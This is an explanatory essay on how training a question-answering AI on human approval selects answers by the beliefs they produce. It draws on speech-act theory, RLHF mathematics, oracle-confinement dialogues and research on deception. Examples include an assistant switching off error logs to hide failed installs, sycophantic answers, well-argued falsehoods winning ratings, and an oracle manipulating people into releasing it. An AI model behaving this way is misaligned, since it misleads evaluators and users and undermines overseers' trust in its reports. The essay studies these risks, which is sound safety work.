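# The evaluator's mind as the environment a question-answering AI acts upon

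## What does the claim say, and what must one know to judge it?

A question-answering AI, which writers on AI safety also call an oracle, is a system whose only outputs are answers to people's questions. According to *Oracle AI*, a wiki entry on the discussion site LessWrong, the philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested the name. An oracle doesn't move machinery or spend money, so it looks safer than an AI that acts in the world. One argument in AI safety for doubting how far this safety extends is that when developers train an oracle to win its readers' approval, training selects answers by the beliefs they produce. The oracle then acts on the reader's mind as a robot acts on the physical world.

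For example, a woman with a headache and disturbed vision might ask a chatbot what to do. The chatbot attributes her symptoms to eye strain or dehydration and recommends rest and water. She can't examine her own retina or brain, but the answer sounds confident enough that she believes it and presses the thumbs-up button. The chatbot's company logs the press and may use it to train the next version.

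The woman is imaginary, but the answer comes from a real survey. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed it to 115 people, mostly in Germany, Britain and Switzerland, as one of 15 chatbot replies about common complaints. The researchers had classed it as inaccurate, but 41 participants agreed that it was accurate, 48 disagreed and 26 were neutral. Although the reply contained the word "probably", participants rated how confident it sounded slightly above the midpoint. The survey is limited because the researchers judged the replies' accuracy without a clinician and the participants did not have the headache themselves. Even so, about a third of them accepted a reply that could have kept a sick person at home.

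Many people are inclined to believe such answers before they read them. In the survey *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), between 63% and 70% of respondents trusted language models at least somewhat for information on health, legal matters, elections, public services and climate change.

### Actions, environments and rewards

The argument uses terms from reinforcement learning, a method that trains a system by trial and reward. For a robot learning to carry a full cup across a room, the *state* is the position of the robot, the cup and the furniture at a given moment. Each movement the robot makes is an *action*. The *environment* is whatever the actions change and the reward depends on, here the room and the things in it. The *reward* is a number that measures how well things went, perhaps the amount of water left in the cup. The *policy* is the rule that gives each possible action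 a probability in each state, and training adjusts it to make actions that earned more reward more probable.

A robot trained to carry water across a slippery floor learns a gait suited to slippery floors, even though its reward function has no term for the floor. The floor affects the policy through the reward, because the robot spills water when it slips and falls, and spills lower its reward.

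An oracle fits the same scheme. Armstrong and O'Rourke's *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017) models it with a start state, a list of possible outputs, and an end state. In the start state, a person has just asked a question. The system then picks an output from the list, and the reward arrives in the end state. The answer is the action, and the policy assigns a probability to every answer the system could give to the question. The model does not specify what happens between the answer and the reward. In the headache case, a woman reads the answer and judges it.

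In 2017, the closest things to an oracle were question-answering programs such as IBM's Watson and Wolfram Alpha, both of which *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) discusses as candidates. The closest are now chatbots built on language models. Many of them also run programs and use websites, but the argument concerns only their answers.

### Training on human feedback

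Developers commonly train these models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), a survey, traces the method to 2017, when Paul Christiano and colleagues trained game-playing and robotic agents by asking people which of two behaviours they preferred. In 2022, OpenAI applied it to a language model to produce InstructGPT, using a recipe that has since become standard.

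The recipe starts from a model that has learned to continue text. Developers first train it on good answers for it to imitate, a stage known as supervised fine-tuning. The model then writes several answers to the same question, and people compare them. From these comparisons the developers train a second model, the *reward model*, which gives any answer a score that predicts how people would judge it. The usual assumption, which statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model, ties the scores to the choices like this:

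P(people prefer y to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here x is the question, y and y′ are two answers, and r is the score. If the scores are equal, the people who compare the answers split evenly. If one answer leads by one point, about 73% prefer it, and if it leads by two points, about 88% do. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review from a statistical perspective, describes this stage as converting people's comparisons into a learned objective.

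In the last stage, policy optimisation, the model answers a large number of questions, the reward model scores the answers, and the training procedure adjusts the policy π to make

average reward − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π₀)

as large as possible. The second term penalises drift. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting policy π₀. A small β keeps the model close to its original answers, and a large β lets it go a long way in pursuit of reward. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, therefore read β as a measure of optimisation pressure. They treat a simpler technique in the same way: a developer can leave the model unchanged, have it write N answers and show the user only the one with the highest score. In that technique N sets the pressure.

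In practice, developers update the comparisons and the reward models many times, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, and they sometimes have another language model do the comparing. They also combine different rewards. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with the company's published behaviour rules, and whether users like the answers among the things the company considers when choosing reward signals. Where a program can check the result, such as by running tests on computer code, the reward need not involve anyone's approval. The argument therefore applies to training only to the extent that the reward comes from approval.

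### Three meanings of "the evaluator"

In discussions of RLHF, "the evaluator" can mean a paid annotator, a user of the finished product, or the reward model that stands in for either of them, though writers often use the term as if it meant one thing.

Companies pay annotators to compare answers, usually to other people's questions, under written guidelines. An annotator may be an expert and may have time to look things up, but neither guarantees a sound judgement. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians answered clinical questions alone and with a language model's help. When a physician had been right alone and the model was wrong, the physician resisted the model's advice 92% of the time if none of its cited sources seemed to support it, but 35% of the time if at least one did. These physicians were not annotators, but an annotator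 with the same training would face the same citations.

A user asks a question because she needs the answer, and she may act on it. If she gives a verdict, she does so by tapping a button. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, explain that companies still want such verdicts because they are free, track what keeps customers satisfied, and allow the company to fit the model to each person. The paper also lists reasons to distrust them: people like answers that support their own view, cannot see everything the system did, and often react before the consequences arrive. If the woman's headache turns out to be serious, she learns this after she has pressed thumbs-up.

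OpenAI used these button presses as a reward in an April 2025 update to its GPT-4o model. It began to withdraw the update within days because the model had become too agreeable. The company thinks that user feedback probably contributed to this, along with other changes. This fault is called *sycophancy*, which means endorsing a user's stated or implied view even when that view is wrong.

The reward model is software that supplies the scores during policy optimisation, and no person need read the answers it scores. It learns from people's judgements of earlier answers. For example, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained one reward model on annotators' judgements of helpfulness, another on their judgements of safety, and a third to predict when users of Meta's chatbot would react to a message with a heart, which happened about once in a thousand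 messages. They optimised a language model against all three. In a live trial, the version that gave predicted hearts the most weight received 28% more hearts from users than the version that gave them no weight.

Because the argument is about beliefs, *evaluator* is best kept for people whose judgements are used in training, whether annotators or users. The reward model imitates evaluators but is not one itself. *Reader* is the wider term for anyone whose beliefs an answer may change, including the many users who never rate an answer.

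### The argument in four lines

With these terms in place, the argument is short.

1. An answer changes its reader's beliefs.
2. The reader's approval depends on the beliefs the reader has after reading.
3. Training selects answers by approval.

Therefore training selects answers by the beliefs they produce.

"Selects" means that training makes some answers more probable and others less so. Suppose a developer used Denecke and Gabarron's 115 participants as evaluators and rewarded each answer about the headache by the number who thought it accurate. Of the three such answers in the survey, the two accurate ones got 92 and 80 votes and the one about eye strain got 41, so training would push the policy towards accurate advice. But no step in this procedure checks what caused the headache. The votes record what the participants believed after reading each answer, and participants who knew less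 medicine might have ranked the answers differently. The policy's environment is therefore the evaluators' belief states, meaning what they hold true and how confidently, just as the robot's environment was the floor. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had this in mind when he called the user's mind the algorithm's environment.

How accurate the selected answers are then depends on how well the evaluators can tell accurate answers from inaccurate ones. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, had physicians grade answers from GPT-3, now several generations old, and showed some of the answers to lay readers without naming the source. The readers called 95% of the high-accuracy answers valid, and 87% of the low-accuracy ones. A reward based on those judgments still favours accuracy, but by eight percentage points, compared with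 34 or more for the headache answers. (The two surveys asked different questions, so the comparison is rough.) The difficulty remains with newer models. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, collected replies from ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 30 patients' posts. Five physicians saw clear differences in quality between the models, while ten lay readers rated all three about equally well. Fifteen raters are too few for a firm conclusion, but a reward based on the lay ratings would have carried very little information about which model gave better medical answers.

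The argument does not require that the system be conscious or intend to deceive anyone, since the selection happens in a training procedure that compares numbers. Nor does it imply that the answers are always false. Among the survey's 15 replies, every accurate one won more agreement than any inaccurate one, and evaluators who respond this way reward the truth more often than not. The argument also differs from an older worry about oracles. Armstrong and O'Rourke deliberately assume the worst case, an oracle of unlimited intelligence that earns its highest reward by persuading people to release it from confinement, whereas the system here may be ordinary and have nothing to escape from.

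Critics can object to each step of the argument. The first premise, that answers change beliefs, seems trivial, because a railway timetable also changes beliefs and nobody thinks of it as acting on a mind. The second is that approval depends on belief, but pupils also approve of a good teacher because of what they have come to believe. If there is something sinister in that, the same is true of all teaching and honest advice. Against the third premise, a critic can reply that the policy is optimised against a reward model, so any errors it learns to exploit are in a piece of software and no mind is involved. The conclusion describes a search for answers that have a certain effect on people, and a critic can object that a system that makes no plans is not searching for anything.

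## In what sense is an answer an action on its reader?

The distinction most philosophers now use to explain how speech can be a kind of action comes from J. L. Austin's *How To Do Things with Words*, a course of lectures published posthumously in 1962. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Langshaw Austin* (2012), the distinction has become close to canonical.

In one of his examples, a man says to another, "You can't do that." Uttering words with a certain meaning is the *locutionary* act. In saying them he protests, which is the *illocutionary* act. By saying them he may stop the other man, bring him to his senses, or merely annoy him. Producing such an effect on what someone feels, thinks or does is the *perlocutionary* act.

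Ordinary grammar reflects the difference between what a speaker does in saying something and what the speaker does by saying it. A speaker can argue a point with the words "I argue that", but can't convince a listener with the words "I convince you that". Convincing requires a change in the listener and arguing doesn't, so an observer can tell whether someone argued a point without knowing whether anybody came to believe it.

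To say that an answer acts on its reader is to make a claim about perlocution, the effects a speaker produces by saying something. When the chatbot tells the woman with the headache that she probably has eye strain, it performs the illocutionary act of advising her and the perlocutionary act of reassuring her. The argument depends only on the reassurance, which is a fact about the woman. It doesn't depend on whether software can give advice, which is open to dispute because illocutionary acts rely on social conventions and perhaps only people can take part in those. The reassurance doesn't have to be intended either. Austin insisted that speakers can produce effects they don't intend, for example by innocently mentioning a consequence that puts the listener off a plan. Even a question can have an effect of this kind, as when asking a woman whether that wasn't her handkerchief in a certain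 bedroom convinces a man that she is an adulteress.

He also thought that words cause things in a fundamentally different sense from a push, because they work through the conventions of language. This counts against comparing a reader to the floor a robot walks on. A reader has to understand an answer and can then refuse to believe it, which makes a mind harder to act on than a floor, and less predictable. The mind can still be the environment, because the reward depends on it even when the action works through comprehension rather than friction.

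### Beliefs as states in a plan

In the 1970s, AI researchers put this philosophy into a form that programs could use. Planning programs of the time described the world as a list of statements and each action as an *operator*, a rule with preconditions, which must be true before the action, and effects, which the action makes true. To find a plan, the program searched for a chain of operators leading from the present state of the world to one in which its goal was true. Cohen and Perrault (1979), in *Elements of a Plan-Based Theory of Speech Acts*, proposed writing speech acts as operators too, so that one plan could contain both talk and physical movement.

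These are four of their operators in simplified form. P stands for any statement and A for any action.

| Operator | What must be true first | What it makes true |
|---|---|---|
| MOVE | The agent is at the starting place and wants to go | The agent is at the destination |
| INFORM | The speaker believes P | The hearer believes that the speaker believes P |
| CONVINCE | The hearer believes that the speaker believes P | The hearer believes P |
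| CAUSE-TO-WANT | The hearer believes that the speaker wants the hearer to do A | The hearer wants to do A |

INFORM also requires that the speaker want to inform, but this is automatically true of anything the planner puts into its own plan. INFORM does not make the hearer believe P, because a hearer can understand a statement and still reject it. CONVINCE produces that belief, but Cohen and Perrault conceded that it does so too easily, since people usually want to know the speaker's reasons. They wrote that a good version would let a program plan persuasive arguments.

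In one of their examples, a planning system, S, is in a room with a man called John, and its goal is for John to be outside. S can work backwards from that goal.

1. John would be outside if he performed MOVE. This requires that he be in the room, which he is, and that he want to leave, which so far he doesn't.
2. CAUSE-TO-WANT would make him want to leave. It requires that John believe S wants him to leave.
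3. INFORM would give him that belief, if S told him "I want you to leave." It requires that S believe this statement, and S does, because John's leaving is already its goal.

Nothing remains to be achieved, so the search stops. S can carry out the plan by speaking one sentence, and if the operators describe John correctly, he then leaves the room. Between the sentence and his exit, the plan passes through two states of John's mind, a belief and a desire. The search treats them as it treats his location, as conditions that some operator must bring about before the next one can apply. Cohen had written a program that could construct most of the plans in the paper, so working software was using belief states as planning states some four decades before ChatGPT.

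John's exit needed no CONVINCE, because he only had to learn what S wanted. Suppose instead that the goal is for John to believe that his train leaves from gate 8. The search now runs back from the goal to CONVINCE, then to INFORM, and ends at INFORM's precondition, that S itself believes the train leaves from gate 8. Nothing else in the plan concerns truth, and this precondition requires only that S believe the statement. CONVINCE depends on what John thinks S believes. If a programmer deleted INFORM's precondition and changed nothing else, the same search would plan lies as readily as reports. Cohen and Perrault noticed a related problem with their definitions, which allowed a speaker to lie to a hearer, learn that the hearer was convinced, and then come to believe the lie because the hearer did.

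Training on approval has no equivalent of that precondition, because an evaluator's rating does not measure whether the system had grounds for what it asserted. That constraint has to come from another source, such as a tendency toward accuracy in the starting model.

The table also makes each operator's effect look more dependable than it is. In *A Practical Nonmonotonic Theory For Reasoning About Speech Acts*, Appelt and Konolige (1988) started from the premise that explaining how people understand speech acts requires first explaining how they revise their beliefs and intentions. A statement has a conventional effect by default, but the hearer's existing beliefs can override it. If John believes that S is joking, he stays where he is. In reinforcement learning terms, the same action leads to different results in different states, and the state here includes the hearer's prior beliefs.

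A chatbot need not contain anything like S's written-out description of John. The operators show only that a sentence, like a physical movement, can be a step in a chain of causes, whether or not the system that produces it has planned the chain.

### Narrowing the answer channel

People who worried about very powerful AI came to this subject because they hoped that a machine confined to answering questions would hardly act at all. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) already count answering as an action, the only kind available to such a machine, which they call an oracle. They assume that the oracle is at least as intelligent as a person and runs on a single computer that its operators can reset, with background information it can read but not alter. They examine ways of controlling it, from physical confinement to programming it to want only to answer. Physical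 confinement does little to protect the people who read the answers, because a clever oracle might exploit their psychological weaknesses as a confidence trickster does. They conclude that an oracle is probably safer than an unconfined AI, but still dangerous.

One response is to limit how much information the AI can pass to its reader. Yudkowsky's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* takes this idea to its extreme in a dialogue. Alice wants to build an AI that only answers questions, and Bob finds fault with each version she proposes.

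Alice begins by sealing the AI in a chamber on the Moon, with one radio link to send answers back, and later runs it inside three layers of simulation. Bob replies that it can still manipulate the humans who receive its answers. Alice says she won't tell it about humans, but Bob thinks it could deduce a lot from its own code. She then limits the answer to a few bits and fixes when it is delivered, so that the AI can't send a message by delaying it. When Bob asks what use such a short answer would be, she suggests asking which of two policies would better get the world through the dangers of AI. Bob wouldn't trust the answer, because the AI might choose the policy that leads to a hostile AI.

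In Alice's last version, people choose a theorem in advance and the oracle tries to prove it in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, the standard axioms for nearly all of mathematics. A program, not a person, checks the proof and outputs 1 if it is valid and 0 if it isn't. Thermite then destroys the checker. Bob agrees that this might work but says it is now useless.

Alice protests that the oracle could settle the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about prime numbers, and advance mathematics a long way. Bob answers that at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works, the hard part is deciding which theorems to prove. The oracle might advance some fields of mathematics by decades, but his own by perhaps a week or a month. Alice then offers to let the oracle suggest theorems as well, but Bob now has the same worry as before, because the oracle again has a rich channel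 for influencing the people who design future AI.

In this dialogue, shortening an oracle's answers reduces both its influence and its usefulness, because an answer of k bits is one of 2^k possible messages. An oracle limited to ten bits can choose among 1,024 messages, and one limited to a single bit has two. With fewer messages to choose from, the oracle has less chance of finding one that moves the reader in a particular direction, and the reader can learn less from the answer. A one-bit answer helps only someone who has already reduced the problem to two options.

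But the number of bits can't be the whole explanation. The question about two policies and the question about a theorem each return a single bit, yet Bob rejects the first arrangement and accepts the second. When the question is about policies, the oracle picks the bit and the reader has to take it on trust. A 1 on the theorem question changes the reader's belief just as an unchecked answer would, but the oracle can get a 1 only by supplying a proof that the checker verifies as valid. It can still get a 0 by withholding a proof, so a 0 doesn't mean that the theorem is unprovable.

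Bob's judgment that the machine is "useless" also depends on his standard, which is whether it would help rescue the world from other dangerous AIs. Most mathematicians would accept a machine that did less. *Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) keeps the check but drops the one-bit limit, describing AI systems that return an ordinary answer together with a proof that a machine can check. This suits questions for which someone can state formally what a correct answer must satisfy, which nobody can yet do for a question about a headache. Other designs let people read the answer but change how the oracle is rewarded, for instance by having it choose its answer as if nobody would read it.

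### Systems that only write

The oracles in these discussions were imaginary and mostly superintelligent. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021), written at DeepMind, applies the question to existing software. It defines a *language agent* as a machine-learning system whose only actions are to produce text, as opposed to a *delegate agent*, which takes physical actions on a person's behalf. A language agent can do more than answer questions, and it need not be as intelligent as a person. GPT-3, then a year old, is one of the paper's examples.

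Most research on AI accidents up to then had assumed a delegate agent, such as a cleaning robot that breaks things. Kenton and colleagues suspected that researchers had neglected language agents because they thought a system that only talks could do little serious harm. Kenton and colleagues challenge that view, though they accept that restricting a system to text arguably makes it safer by giving it less direct control over the world. The restriction can fail if someone connects the text to a machine that obeys it, or if the system persuades the people in charge to give it more freedom. Even if the restriction holds, the system may still be able to affect its own training. If its reward is people's feedback, it may come to manipulate those people into giving better feedback, which Kenton and colleagues find especially worrying because language is so convincing.

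### The triviality objection

A critic may object that this makes something ordinary seem mysterious. Someone types 17 × 23 into a pocket calculator, reads 391 and believes it. If the calculator has thereby acted on a mind, then saying the same of a chatbot tells us nothing specific to chatbots. LessWrong's entry on oracles supports this objection by classing a question-answering system without goals as merely a calculator of outputs from inputs, not an AI.

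The objection is right about the first premise. Austin made the same point in a footnote, where he said that giving people plain information almost always affects what they do, and that this is unsurprising. He added that a statement can be true or false no matter how many effects it has. An oracle that was never wrong would constantly change its readers' beliefs, and they would be better off for it, so no danger follows from the premise that answers change beliefs. But the premise, though trivial, is enough to refute the comforting inference Alice began with, that a system with no hands is cut off from the world.

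Taking the argument further requires a distinction between having an effect and being selected for it. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but natural selection favoured hearts for the pumping, and an animal whose heart pumped silently would have done just as well. Similarly, even if every answer affects belief, those effects may or may not explain why the system gives one answer rather than another.

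Suppose two companies each make a program that tells shopkeepers how much tax they owe. The first company tests its versions against a list of correct totals and keeps the one with the fewest mistakes. The second keeps the one that earns the most stars from users. A shopkeeper who owes £4,310 can't check the calculation, and she would give four stars to a program that told her the correct figure and five to one that told her £3,910. Both programs leave her believing a figure, but the first company's procedure favours £4,310 and the second's favours £3,910.

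Now suppose she trains as an accountant and would give £3,910 one star. Her tax hasn't changed, and neither has the answer that the first company's testing favours, but her stars now favour £4,310. We can therefore tell the two cases apart by keeping the facts fixed, changing the readers, and seeing whether the favoured answer changes. If it does, selection works through the readers' reactions. This alone doesn't show that anything is wrong, because a good teacher also explains the same fact differently to a child and to a colleague, and whether adapting to the reader in this way resembles manipulation is a separate question.

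Kenton and colleagues build a similar distinction into their definition of deception, which they adapt from the biologists Searcy and Nowicki's work on animal signals. A system deceives a person when three conditions hold:

1. The person registers some signal from the system, which may include the system's withholding one.
2. The person responds in a way that benefits the system and that would be appropriate if the signal meant that X was the case.
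3. X is not the case.

A trained system benefits when it gets a higher reward or a lower *loss*, the error score that training is meant to reduce. The definition does not require intention, and the authors chose it partly because nobody knows how to establish what an AI system intends.

The benefit condition separates deception from error. Suppose the woman's headache has a serious cause. She reads that it's probably eye strain, rests, and presses thumbs-up, all of which would be appropriate if the chatbot were right. If the company uses the button presses as a reward, her response benefits the system and the reply counts as deceptive. If the company discards the presses, and nothing else she does affects the reward, the identical reply is only a mistake. The paper has a practical reason for making the classification depend on how the button press is used. Mistakes arise in countless ways,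 some of them by chance, and no one can expect to remove them all, but the developer decides what counts as a benefit and can change it.

Kenton and colleagues' condition identifies replies that selection could reinforce, even if it has not yet done so. A reply might earn a reward by luck the first time a model produces it, before training has made such replies more likely, and the definition would already call it deceptive. Whether selection then reinforces such replies depends on what the training procedure does next and on whether enough other evaluators react the same way. The definition also includes white lies that leave the reader better off. Kenton and colleagues accept this because they would rather know about such cases than overlook them.

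The critic could also object that calculators have to please their customers. A manufacturer whose machines got sums wrong would soon go out of business, so buyers have been selecting calculators by approval for as long as shops have sold them. This is true, and it shows that selection by approval can be harmless. People can redo a sum on paper or on another machine, and a wrong total tends to come to light when the money doesn't add up, so the calculators that customers approve of are nearly always correct. The woman with the headache had neither kind of check when she pressed the button.

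Kenton and colleagues raise the same issue when they discuss *debate*, a proposed training method in which two AI systems argue before a human judge. They warn that any system with an incentive to convince people may deceive them, since a simple lie is sometimes easier to get across than a complicated truth. They still favour debate because they hope that what people find convincing will correlate well with what is true.

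## How does rewarding approval become a search over beliefs?

Whether people are convinced by what is true depends on the people, and a short formula shows how. When a reader has asked question x and read answer y, she is in some belief state b(x, y), which includes her opinion of how competent the source is. Suppose her rating depends only on that state. Then the reward is

r(x, y) = A(b(x, y))

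where A, for approval, is the rule that turns a belief state into a number.

When the woman with the headache sends her question, x and her existing medical knowledge are fixed, so the system can vary only its answer, y. Each possible answer would leave her in some belief state, and a state is *reachable* if at least one answer would produce it. Many states are unreachable. For example, no answer will convince her that her head doesn't hurt. To maximize r, the system has to give an answer that leads to the reachable state she approves of most. All answers that lead there earn the same reward.

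The formula leaves out the facts about what is causing her headache, which we can call w. If she can only read the answer, w doesn't affect her belief state, and "it's probably eye strain" earns the same thumbs-up whether she has tired eyes or a bleed in the brain. If a doctor examines her before she presses the button, her belief state becomes b(x, y, w), and the same answer earns different rewards depending on what is wrong with her. A neurologist with a headache might not need the examination, because she knows which symptoms eye strain can't explain. In every case, the truth affects which answer earns the most reward only to the extent that w affects b.

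Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) derived a formula closely related to this one in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. Their evaluator sees only part of what an AI assistant did, forms a belief about the rest, and rates the work by how good she expects it to be given that belief. They proved that under these conditions standard RLHF, even with unlimited comparisons, rewards the assistant for how good its work looks to her.

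In one of their examples, the assistant must install some software, and the evaluator reads only a log file. The assistant can install the software normally, in which case a failure leaves an error message in the log. It can also switch off error messages before installing, or not try at all. If the log doesn't mention the software, the evaluator has to guess whether the assistant hid a failure or never tried. If she rarely suspects a hidden failure, the assistant gets the most reward by switching the messages off. The model leaves out assistants that tell people what they have done, so it may understate the problem for an oracle, whose evaluator often has only its statements to judge by.

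Lang and colleagues also showed that when this kind of training settles on a policy that isn't truly the best, the policy has at least one of two faults. It may lead the evaluator to overrate its work by more than a best policy would, which they call *deceptive inflation*. Or it may sacrifice some real performance to stop her from underrating its work, which they call *overjustification*. They compare the second fault to a PhD student who gives his supervisor an accurate picture of last week's work but spends their whole weekly meeting doing so, leaving no time to plan the next week.

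### From ratings to probabilities

At optimisation pressure β, the policy π that maximises RLHF's training objective, average reward minus (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π₀), has a simple form:

π_β(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × e^(βr(x, y)) / Z

Each answer's original probability is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward. Z is the total of these products over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one. If one answer's reward is 0.5 higher than another's, a β of 2 multiplies its probability relative to the other's by about 2.7, and a β of 10 multiplies it by about 148.

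The proof is short. Taking logarithms of the formula gives r in terms of π_β, π₀ and Z. Substituting that into the training objective gives, for any policy π,

average reward − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π₀) = (1/β) × log Z − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π_β)

The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative, and it is zero only when π and π_β are identical. So π_β gives the highest value.

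The formula is much older than chatbots. Physicists call it the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and control theorists derived it for their own problems in the 2000s. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

Now put A(b) in place of r. The factor e^(βA(b)) is the same for every answer that leads to the same belief state. Adding up the probabilities of all those answers gives

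P_β(b) = P₀(b) × e^(βA(b)) / Z

where P₀(b) is the chance that the starting model's answer leaves the reader in state b, and P_β(b) is the chance after training. This is the same formula with belief states in the place of answers, and it gives "a search over beliefs" an exact meaning. Training moves probability from belief states that readers like less to ones they like more. Among answers that lead to the same state, it leaves the proportions as they were. Suppose that 70% of the starting model's answers that would leave the woman calm and fairly sure she has eye strain are correct. After any amount of this training, 70% of the answers that leave her in exactly that state are still correct.

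Real training only approximates π_β. As Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, point out, computing it exactly would mean adding up a score for every possible continuation of a text, and there are far too many. Showing the user only the highest-scoring of N answers, known as best-of-N selection, avoids this sum. If no two answers tie, its policy is

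π_N(y | x) = N × π₀(y | x) × U(y)^(N−1)

where U(y) is the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than y. With N = 8, an answer at the very top becomes eight times as probable as before, and an answer in the middle of the ranking becomes one-sixteenth as probable. Khalaf and colleagues compare the risk to the *winner's curse* in auctions. The highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated what the item was worth, and the highest-scoring answer is often one whose score overstates its quality.

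### A worked example

Suppose the reward is the reader's confidence, from 0 to 1, that the answer is right. The starting model gives four types of answer, and the two readers disagree about only one of them. The numbers are invented.

| Type of answer | Starting probability | Confidence of a reader who can't check | Confidence of a reader who can |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and plain | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
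| True and well argued | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| False and well argued | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| False and plain | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The first reader trusts the well-argued falsehood slightly more than the well-argued truth. This can happen because an invented explanation can leave out the awkward details that a true one has to include. People are also often highly confident in something false. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people judged claims with the help of retrieved passages, a language model's explanations, or both. Even when their judgements were wrong, their average confidence was above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1.

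The formula for π_β gives these results for the four types. Accuracy is the probability that an answer is true, and approval is the average reward.

| β | Accuracy, reader can't check | Approval, reader can't check | Accuracy, reader can check | Approval, reader can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.700 | 0.625 | 0.700 | 0.565 |
| 0.5 | 0.703 | 0.635 | 0.724 | 0.574 |
| 2 | 0.698 | 0.667 | 0.790 | 0.603 |
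| 10 | 0.470 | 0.833 | 0.973 | 0.759 |

Accuracy rises from 70% to 97% with the reader who can check. When the reader can't, it rises very slightly to a peak near β = 0.9, falls below its starting value at about β = 1.8, and drops to 47% at β = 10. Well-argued falsehoods then make up 52% of the answers, up from 10% at the start. At β = 50, only about 8% of the answers are true. The two systems started with the same model and went through the same training, and differed only in how one type of answer affected the reader's confidence.

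Approval rises for both readers. A developer who watched only the ratings would think both systems were improving, and would see higher ratings for the one that had become less accurate.

The first reader's early gain is tiny under this formula but easy to see with best-of-N. She ends up with a false answer if at least one of the N candidates is a well-argued falsehood, which beats everything else, or if all N are plain falsehoods. Her accuracy is therefore 0.9^N − 0.2^N, which is 70% with one candidate, 77% with two, 72% with three, 65% with four and 43% with eight. Choosing between two answers mainly filters out plain falsehoods, which even this reader tends to doubt. With eight candidates, there is a 57% chance that at least one is a well-argued falsehood.

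### Why accuracy rises and then falls

Shapira and colleagues proved three theorems that explain this pattern. They apply to any feature of an answer, such as being false, being long, or agreeing with the user's mistake. Let g be 1 for answers with the feature and 0 for the rest. The theorems use the *covariance* between g and some other quantity, which is positive when answers with the feature average more of that quantity than answers without it.

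By the first theorem,

change in the feature's frequency = Cov₀(g, e^(βr)) / Z

where Cov₀ is the covariance among the starting model's answers. So a feature becomes more common if the answers that have it get larger weights on average, whether or not anyone wanted the feature. For a yes-or-no feature, this is the same as

change in the feature's frequency = p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p is the feature's starting frequency, m₁ is the average of e^(βr) among answers that have the feature, and m₀ is the average among answers that don't.

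When the feature in the worked example is falsehood, p is 0.3. For the reader who can't check, the average weight at β = 0.5 is 1.36 for false answers and 1.38 for true ones, so falsehood becomes slightly rarer. At β = 10, the average weight is about 2,761 for false answers and 1,048 for true ones. Z is then about 1,562, and by the formula the share of false answers rises by 0.23, so accuracy falls from 0.70 to 0.47.

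The factor p × (1 − p) also means that a knowledgeable starting model offers some protection. If a model almost never makes a certain mistake, p is close to zero and moderate pressure amplifies the mistake very little. Shapira and colleagues conclude that amplification nearly disappears when the starting model is confident of the facts regardless of what the user thinks.

The second theorem covers weak pressure. When β is small, e^(βr) is close to 1 + βr, so the direction of change depends on the average reward. In the example, true answers start with an average reward of 0.636 and false ones with 0.600, because the many plain falsehoods pull the false average down. A lemma in the same paper shows that, at each value of β, the feature's rate of change equals its covariance with reward under the policy reached so far. As β grows, plain falsehoods become too rare to pull the average down. By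 β = 0.9, the remaining false answers have the same average reward as the true ones, about 0.643, and accuracy stops rising. Beyond that point, false answers receive more reward on average than true ones.

The third theorem gives the matching result for best-of-N:

change in the feature's frequency = N × Cov₀(g, U^(N−1))

When N is large, U^(N−1) is close to zero for all but the highest-scoring answers. The outcome then depends on what those answers are like, no matter how sensible the reader's other judgements are.

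Sometimes weak pressure does harm and strong pressure helps, as in an example from Shapira and colleagues. Suppose every answer that agrees with a user's mistake gets a reward of 1. Of the answers that correct the mistake, 99% get 0, but the other 1% are so good that they get 3. Agreement has the higher average reward, so weak pressure makes it more common. Once the pressure β passes about 2.25, the rare excellent corrections are favored so heavily that correction becomes more common than it was at the start. Khalaf and colleagues list four patterns that true quality can follow as pressure increases: rising throughout, rising then falling, falling then rising, or falling from the start.

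Researchers have measured the rise and fall in larger systems. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which Gao and colleagues used a fixed reward model in place of human annotators and trained other reward models to imitate it. When they optimised a policy against the imitations, the score from the original model first rose with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, then levelled off or fell.

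Aouad and his co-authors asked how this depends on the amount of data. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters to supply up to 300,000 comparisons, then trained much smaller models on them. The achievable gain grew roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence they allowed. More comparisons therefore justify more pressure, but the increase is slow. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit that the data places on the gain by about 41%.

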